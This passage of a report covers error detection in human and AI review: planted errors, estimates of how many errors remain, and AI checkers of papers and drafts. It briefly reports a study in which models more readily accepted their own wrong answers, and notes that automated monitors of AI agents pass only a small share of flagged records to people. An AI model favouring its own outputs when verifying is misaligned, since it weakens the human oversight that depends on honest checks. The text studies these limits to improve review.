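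The increase is tiny, but the organization has paid two or six more people to get it. When individuals miss 30% of errors, a majority vote of three people misses only 21.6%. The low-prevalence effect removes this benefit by raising individual miss rates toward 50%.

A vote is the wrong rule for statements that a source can settle, because somebody can look up a date even if only one reviewer of three doubts it. Following up every doubt would reduce the misses in this example from 51.1% to 13.3%, the chance that all three reviewers overlook the same blast. It would also require more lookups, since three reviewers who each wrongly query 3% of correct statements would together query up to 8.7% of them.

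Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the gain would be smaller. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that two searchers together missed at least as many targets as the better of the two did alone, as Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

### Bursts, probes and fake weapons

Wolfe and colleagues had more success with bursts of frequent targets. In the same set of experiments, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage for weapons without feedback, and 2% of the images contained one. At intervals, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half the bags contained a weapon, and told participants after each of these images whether they were right. Participants' miss rate was then no higher for the rare weapons than for the frequent ones. However, false alarms also rose and d' stayed about the same, so the bursts had made people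 readier to flag a bag but no better at telling which bags contained weapons.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the occasions when they had correctly answered "absent". Participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

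Two later studies of professionals were more encouraging. Bursts made cytologists and newly trained airport screeners more willing to flag and also raised their sensitivity. Chen and Howe suggest that the results differed because rarity had lowered sensitivity in these two tasks, so the bursts could restore it. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport screeners' improvement carried over into a final set of bags in which weapons were rare again.

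The effect may not last long. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which it wore off over a few dozen images. It may also depend on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 people judge whether skin lesions were cancerous, in blocks of 80 images. A block with 50% cancers made people more likely to call lesions cancerous in the next block, but only if they had received feedback.

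Chen and Howe tried to prevent fading by planting targets throughout the task. In their simulated breast screening, 4% of the real images contained a target. In one condition, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. Participants knew about the additions, because radiologists would have to know too.

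When the targets looked roughly like tumors, the readers with planted targets probably found more of the real ones, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Their sensitivity was no higher than the paired readers'. An easier version with letters gave only weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. Their experiments were small, with seven pairs of readers in each. They compared planted targets with double reading, so they don't show how planted targets would affect someone who already works alone.

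In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered probes, which are single images with a known target, among the ordinary images. After each probe, the program circled the target. In their first experiment, people searched 250 displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 probes increased the share of real targets they found, about as much as a burst in the middle did, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

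This looks like better detection without extra false alarms, and Becker and colleagues suggest that sensitivity rose. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d', so a change of criterion remains possible, as in the easy vigilance tasks.

Their eye-tracking experiment is stronger evidence. Participants searched for a T or an O, and the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers added probes. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The probes had no reliable effect on how often people looked at a target and dismissed it, or on how many items they inspected before giving up. The probes apparently helped people direct their gaze without helping them recognize what they looked at.

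In another experiment with Ts and Os, some participants saw probes with only one of the letters. These participants found more of that letter but no more of the other. If an office plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may catch more wrong dates but no more invented references.

In the last experiment, probes helped people find the letter that appeared in 80% of them, even without feedback. People found the letter that appeared in the other 20% more often only if the program pointed out the target afterward.

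Airports routinely use the same idea. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn afterward that the threats were fake. Many countries require it. European screeners who find too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

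Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system had higher detection rates than those that didn't, and screeners called the work more engaging. Without false alarm rates, the higher detection rates don't show whether screeners recognize weapons better or only stop more bags. Performance data from the American system are classified.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the fake threats. That figure may overstate their skill. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Spotting a fake because it looks pasted in teaches a screener little about finding real guns.

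### Estimating how many errors remain

Even if planted errors don't improve anyone's reading, they can help estimate how many errors a review has left behind. Suppose an office plants S errors and reviewers find s of them, along with n real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers have found a share s/S of both, so the real total is about

nS/s.

For example, suppose an office plants 20 errors in 20 briefs, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 7 real errors. The estimated total of real errors is 7 × 20/14, or 10, so 3 remain. But finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from 46% to 88%, which puts the total of real errors between about 8 and 15.

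Two independent readers can make a similar estimate without planting anything. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the method for proofreading. If the first reader finds A errors, the second finds B, and C of these are the same, the total is about

AB/C.

Suppose the first reader found 30 errors (A), the second found 24 (B), and both found 20 of the same errors (C). The second reader then caught two-thirds of the 30 errors the first reader found. If the second reader also caught two-thirds of all the errors, there are 36 in total, because 24 is two-thirds of 36. Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 20, or 34 different errors, so about 2 remain unfound.

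The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the readers had 18 errors in common instead of 20, the estimate would be 40 errors, with 4 unfound. The office also has to remove false alarms before counting. Two readers seldom raise the same false alarm, so false alarms would inflate A and B more than C and make the estimate too high.

When errors are rare, the counts are too small to give a useful estimate. If two readers each find seven errors in twenty briefs, the estimated total is about 12 if four of the errors are the same and about 8 if six are. Planting more errors can make the planted-error estimate somewhat steadier, but the number of real errors to count stays small.

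Both methods usually underestimate the total if some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 real errors, half easy and half hard, and each reader independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First reader finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Second reader finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
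| Both find | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 74 |

The combined estimate is 50 × 50/34, or about 74. The readers found 66 different errors, so they would conclude that 8 remain, when 34 do. They agree often because both find the easy errors, but under the formula, frequent agreement implies that both are thorough.

Planting only easy errors causes the same mistake. The first reader would find 80% of the planted errors and 50 real ones, and the office would estimate a total of 50/0.8, or about 63 real errors. The estimate is right only if the planted errors are, on average, as hard to find as the real ones.

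In the table, separate estimates for easy and hard errors give the correct total. In practice, an office could sort errors by whether a reader needs the source to see them. But the estimate for the hard errors depends on an overlap of two. With an overlap of one, the estimate would be 100, and with no overlap, the formula would divide by zero.

Errors that nobody finds can't enter either estimate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71, and the eleven systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. For instance, no system flagged the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

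Litvak considered using catch rates for planted errors to estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch 10% of one kind, the true number should be ten times the number they find. This doesn't work for a kind that reviewers never catch, because they find zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The office would need other evidence for that kind, such as complaints from readers or a slow audit against the sources.

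### Planting errors in text

Realistic errors are hard to make. The errors in Litvak's first batch were so basic that the AI models found too many of them for the test to be useful, and it took several more attempts to produce subtle ones. Changing a figure in a brief can also leave a percentage or total elsewhere that no longer fits, so a reader could catch the planted error from the text alone, when catching a real one would require the source.

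The office should probably model planted errors on real ones it has already caught or received complaints about. Since probes helped only with targets like themselves, it should plant each kind of error it cares about, including omissions. It should also vary the number of planted errors in each brief, because reviewers who know there is always exactly one may stop reading when they find it.

Constant feedback tends to make people stricter when targets are rare, so an office should concentrate its feedback on errors, as the airport system does. But it shouldn't exaggerate how many errors people miss. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which inflated reports of missed cancers made people flag too much.

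An office that wants to know its reviewers' normal catch rate should plant few errors while measuring it. Epping and colleagues recommend separating the items used to measure performance, which should have the true error rate, from those used to train people. Even one planted error in every fourth 50-statement brief raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.5%. At that pace, planting 50 errors takes 200 briefs, and a measured catch rate of 70% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

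Planted errors are harder to remove from text than from luggage scans. A fake gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but a planted wrong date is in the document that the office is about to send. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors, 30 out of every 100 remain after the review. The office therefore needs a clean copy, a log of every change, and software that restores the original wording whether or not the reviewer noticed the error. This can go wrong if the reviewer has rewritten the paragraph. For court filings or replies to patients, it would be safer to plant errors only in practice documents that can't be sent.

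The extra work may still be worthwhile. In twenty briefs with 1,000 statements and ten real errors, raising the error rate to 10% means turning 90 correct statements into wrong ones. If the reviewer spends three minutes resolving each, that adds 4.5 hours. If the catch rate for real errors rises by eight percentage points, about as much as in the eye-tracking experiment, the reviewer catches 0.8 more of them on average. If each missed error wastes ten hours, this saves eight hours, for a net saving of 3.5. But inventing 90 plausible errors also takes time, and the reviewer may query more correct statements, which together could easily use up those 3.5 hours. Planting only a few errors to measure the catch rate takes much less time.

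The eight-point gain comes from a study of students looking for letters, and the evidence that planting errors keeps people alert comes from studies that used pictures. In the studies of AI-written text covered so far, such as the test with patient messages, researchers planted errors to measure reviewers' performance and didn't try to improve it.

Planting errors would also reveal little about how well human readers catch them where software does most of the reviewing. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Whether a person caught a planted error there would depend mostly on whether the software passed it on.

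## Letting software search for errors first

An office can have software search the draft first and give the reviewer a list of suspected errors. Like planting errors, this can make reviewers come across errors more often. If the software is good, most items on the list are real errors, and the reviewer no longer has to find one wrong statement among ninety-nine sound ones. But the draft still contains the errors the software missed.

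### A checker for machine-learning papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built such a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published machine-learning papers. The model first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicts a table, and then rechecked its findings to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

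The researchers measured precision, the share of flags that are right, on 60 papers picked at random from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 flags and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%.

The researchers measured recall, the share of all errors that the checker finds, on different papers, because nobody knew how many errors the earlier ones contained. They took five papers that team members had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six errors in every copy. They ran the checker three times on each copy, and on average it found 60% of the 90 planted errors.

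Both figures are rough. The true precision may be somewhat lower, because the researchers were judging their own software and saw its explanation before judging each flag, which makes this dependent verification. With 90 planted errors, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and errors planted in five papers may not resemble those that authors and peer reviewers miss. If both figures are accurate, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes and the checker overlooks 2.6 of them.

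### Judging a list of flags

When five in six flagged passages contain real errors, reviewers have little reason to hesitate before calling something wrong. False flags are now the rare items, and a reviewer who has confirmed ten flags in a row may confirm the eleventh without looking closely, turning a correct statement into a wrong one. Someone who accepted all 316 flags would have changed 53 correct passages.

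The checker also labeled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious. The researchers considered 86 serious, including 62 of those 76. A reviewer who read only the flags labeled potentially serious would have missed 24 of the 86.

Flagging a possible error saves time because the reviewer knows where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on applications for American food assistance. In one version, software only ranked the applications by risk, and staff had to search the riskiest for errors. In another, AI also flagged specific discrepancies. Ranking alone cost about seven times as much for the same purpose. The result depends on assumed figures, including that 80% of flags are right and that staff need five minutes to check a flag but ten to search one part of an application. Under these assumptions, staff correct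 one error for about every eight minutes they spend on flags.

High precision is harder to achieve on drafts with fewer errors. If 1,000 statements contain ten errors and a checker finds six of them, it can raise only about one false flag and still have 83% of its flags be correct.

### The errors that remain

Suppose the software finds six of those ten errors and the reviewer corrects all six. The other four are spread over nearly 1,000 statements, or one for every five briefs. Without the software, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would have left three of the ten. With it, fewer than three remain as long as the reviewer catches more than a quarter of the other four.

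That is a low bar, but the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because they are rarer and probably harder to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on research papers with planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, and almost every system caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. But an error that is hard for software to find may be easier for a person. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly criticized different paragraphs of the same papers.

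Once the software has run, the reviewer also has less reason to keep looking. If a missed error wastes ten hours, a three-minute lookup saves six minutes on average when 1% of statements are wrong, but only 2.4 minutes when 0.4% are wrong. An office facing those numbers should stop looking up every statement after the software has run and accept that some of the last four errors will get through.

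### Cancers outside the box

Marks from software may also make people search the unmarked parts less thoroughly. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested this on people with no medical training. They pasted a cancerous mass into 2% of the mammograms. In one experiment, 24 people searched without help. In another, 24 people saw a red box on some images and knew that it would probably mark the cancer if there was one. Of the 100 cancers, 60 were inside the box, 20 were in images where the box was in the wrong place, and 20 were in images without a box.

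| Condition | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| No software in use | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| Software in use, but no box | 25.8% |

When the software failed to mark a cancer, people using it missed that cancer two and a half times as often as people without software. Over all 100 cancers, the group with software missed 11.5%, so the software did not help overall. But this group searched 5,000 images in which cancers were rare, while the other group searched 1,000, so boredom may explain some of the extra misses.

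The results changed when people had to look for several kinds of masses. The group without software missed 20% of the cancers. The group with software missed about 10% overall, but 24% when the box was in the wrong place and 16% when there was no box. It also reported a mass in about 36% of the images that had none, compared with 13% for the group without software. The boxes seem to have made people much more willing to report a mass anywhere, which would hide any loss of attention to unmarked areas.

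The order of work matters too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared immediately. When Kunar showed the boxes only after people had searched the image and given an answer, which they could then change, they missed 21% without raising more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the boxes, they chose to see them for only 34% of the images and missed 32% of the cancers.

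Warnings were less useful. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) strongly warned people that the software could be wrong. When half the images contained a mass, people who got this warning missed fewer masses that lay outside the software's misplaced box. The warning reduced false alarms but not misses when only 10% of images contained a mass.

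These results suggest that office reviewers should read the draft before they open the software's list. The evidence applies only loosely to text, because the participants were not experts and, in the first experiments, often answered within about a second. A reviewer who spends several minutes on a brief has more chance to look beyond the marked passages, but could also decide to read only those.

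### Highlighted errors at Accenture

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024, describes an experiment in which the consulting firm Accenture and MIT researchers tried adding marks to AI-written text. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. Each had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

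The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a list of omissions in blue. The third also saw purple marks on passages that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably correct. The highlighting tool didn't exist yet, so the researchers produced the marks using algorithms and human work. They deliberately left some errors unmarked.

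| Highlighting | Omissions detected | Time compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Possible errors, omissions and probably correct passages | 48% | 43% longer for one summary, 61% for the other |

People with plain text also missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. The marks on probably correct passages seem to have wasted time, since people who saw them took much longer without finding more omissions. An office that buys a checking tool might do well to turn these marks off.

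The MIT Sloan Management Review article gives only the differences between miss rates, not the rates themselves, and doesn't separate marked errors from unmarked ones. Its figures therefore can't show whether highlighting helped people catch more of the unmarked errors by making them more careful in general, or led them to catch fewer by drawing their attention away, as the boxes on the mammograms may have done.

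Highlighting didn't change people's confidence. All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, so an office can't use such a survey to tell whether its tool works. The finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so an error nobody noticed had a good chance of ending up in the final version.

### What newer checkers find

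AI checkers have improved quickly since the test of GPT-5 on machine-learning papers. In *FLAWS*, from late 2025, Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that undermined papers' main claims. GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. In the 2026 test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best systems found 70.6% of the errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 81.1% in 15 machine-learning papers. The two tests planted different kinds of errors, so the gain isn't all due to better models. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current checkers may do better still.

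An AI check can find most of the errors in a text or hardly any, depending on the model. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download. They found 12.1% of the planted errors, or 22.2% when told to compare figures and claims across the paper.

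Checkers have trouble with the same errors that a human reader misses without the source. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of the misrepresented citations, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues developed themselves, has to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the text. Several systems did better on citations in machine learning, apparently because the models had learned that literature in training. A company's internal documents are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so an office should make sure that its checker opens them.

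Running more checkers finds more errors but gives the reviewer more to read. The eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 errors Litvak planted, but they also made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before duplicates are removed. At one minute per comment, a reviewer would need about six hours for each paper. GPT-5.5's best run cost 30 cents per paper, or about four cents for each planted error it found, so almost all the expense is the reviewer's time. Many of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right, because the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check those comments.

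In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper.

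This comparison somewhat favors the AI reviewers, because they could make only five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and may have included more minor points. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, often because they didn't know a subfield's methods or lost track of material in a long paper. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The study shows that AI criticisms are worth a reviewer's time, but it can't show what share of the papers' errors they cover, since nobody knows how many errors there are.

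### Shared blind spots

A checker is less useful if it overlooks the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the criticisms raised by pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This overlap could mean that AI reviewers agree on real problems, so tests with known right answers provide better evidence.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had given each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, for example, would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

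Using a different model therefore helps, but different models also make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give 33%, because each question had three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise found that pairing models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors but leaves a shared blind spot.

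Shared blind spots also limit how much an office gains by running a checker repeatedly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own probability of getting past the checker. Suppose a draft has ten errors. The checker can never detect three of them, and it catches each of the other seven with probability 6/7. One run leaves four errors on average, as in the earlier example.

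| Runs of the checker | Errors left if every error is equally hard | Errors left if the checker can't see three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Someone who tested the checker only once couldn't tell these two cases apart. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional planted errors. This result is closer to the case in the right-hand column.

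*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a stronger model makes subtler errors, which a given checker is less likely to catch even if the two models have nothing in common. An office that upgrades its writing model but keeps the old checker could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors.

For the same reason, GPT-5's recall may be lower on AI drafts than the 60% it reached on machine-learning papers. In those papers, it was looking for errors that researchers had planted in their own work, not errors that a similar model had made. An office that wants to learn how well a checker works on its drafts needs to test it on real errors from those drafts, such as those reported by reviewers and readers.

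### Output that a program can check completely

For some kinds of output, a program can check everything and miss nothing. For example, a proof checker goes through a mathematical proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the previous ones. It checks every step in the same way, so it remains just as reliable when the proof is long and errors are rare.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic applied this to software. Its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

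Software can check these proofs for mistakes, but a person still has to read the statement of what each one proves. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. That proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right answers, and someone in an office that uses the program has to decide whether those limits matter for its work. The statement is usually short enough to study word by word.

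Software can also check parts of an ordinary brief. It can add up a column, search a court opinion for a quoted sentence or look up whether a case exists. Simple checks like these would have exposed the error in the Home Depot memo, which listed higher sales for product lines than for the whole company, and the invented case in *Lacey*.

Somebody still has to choose the right check. Arithmetic alone would not have exposed CNET's mistake about what a saver would "earn". A program would also have needed a rule that earnings exclude the deposit, and an editor who thought to write that rule would probably have noticed the error anyway. Most prose can't be checked by rules like this. No formal rule can settle whether an Arizona decision is good evidence of what California courts think, or whether a reply to a worried parent leaves out a question a doctor should have asked.
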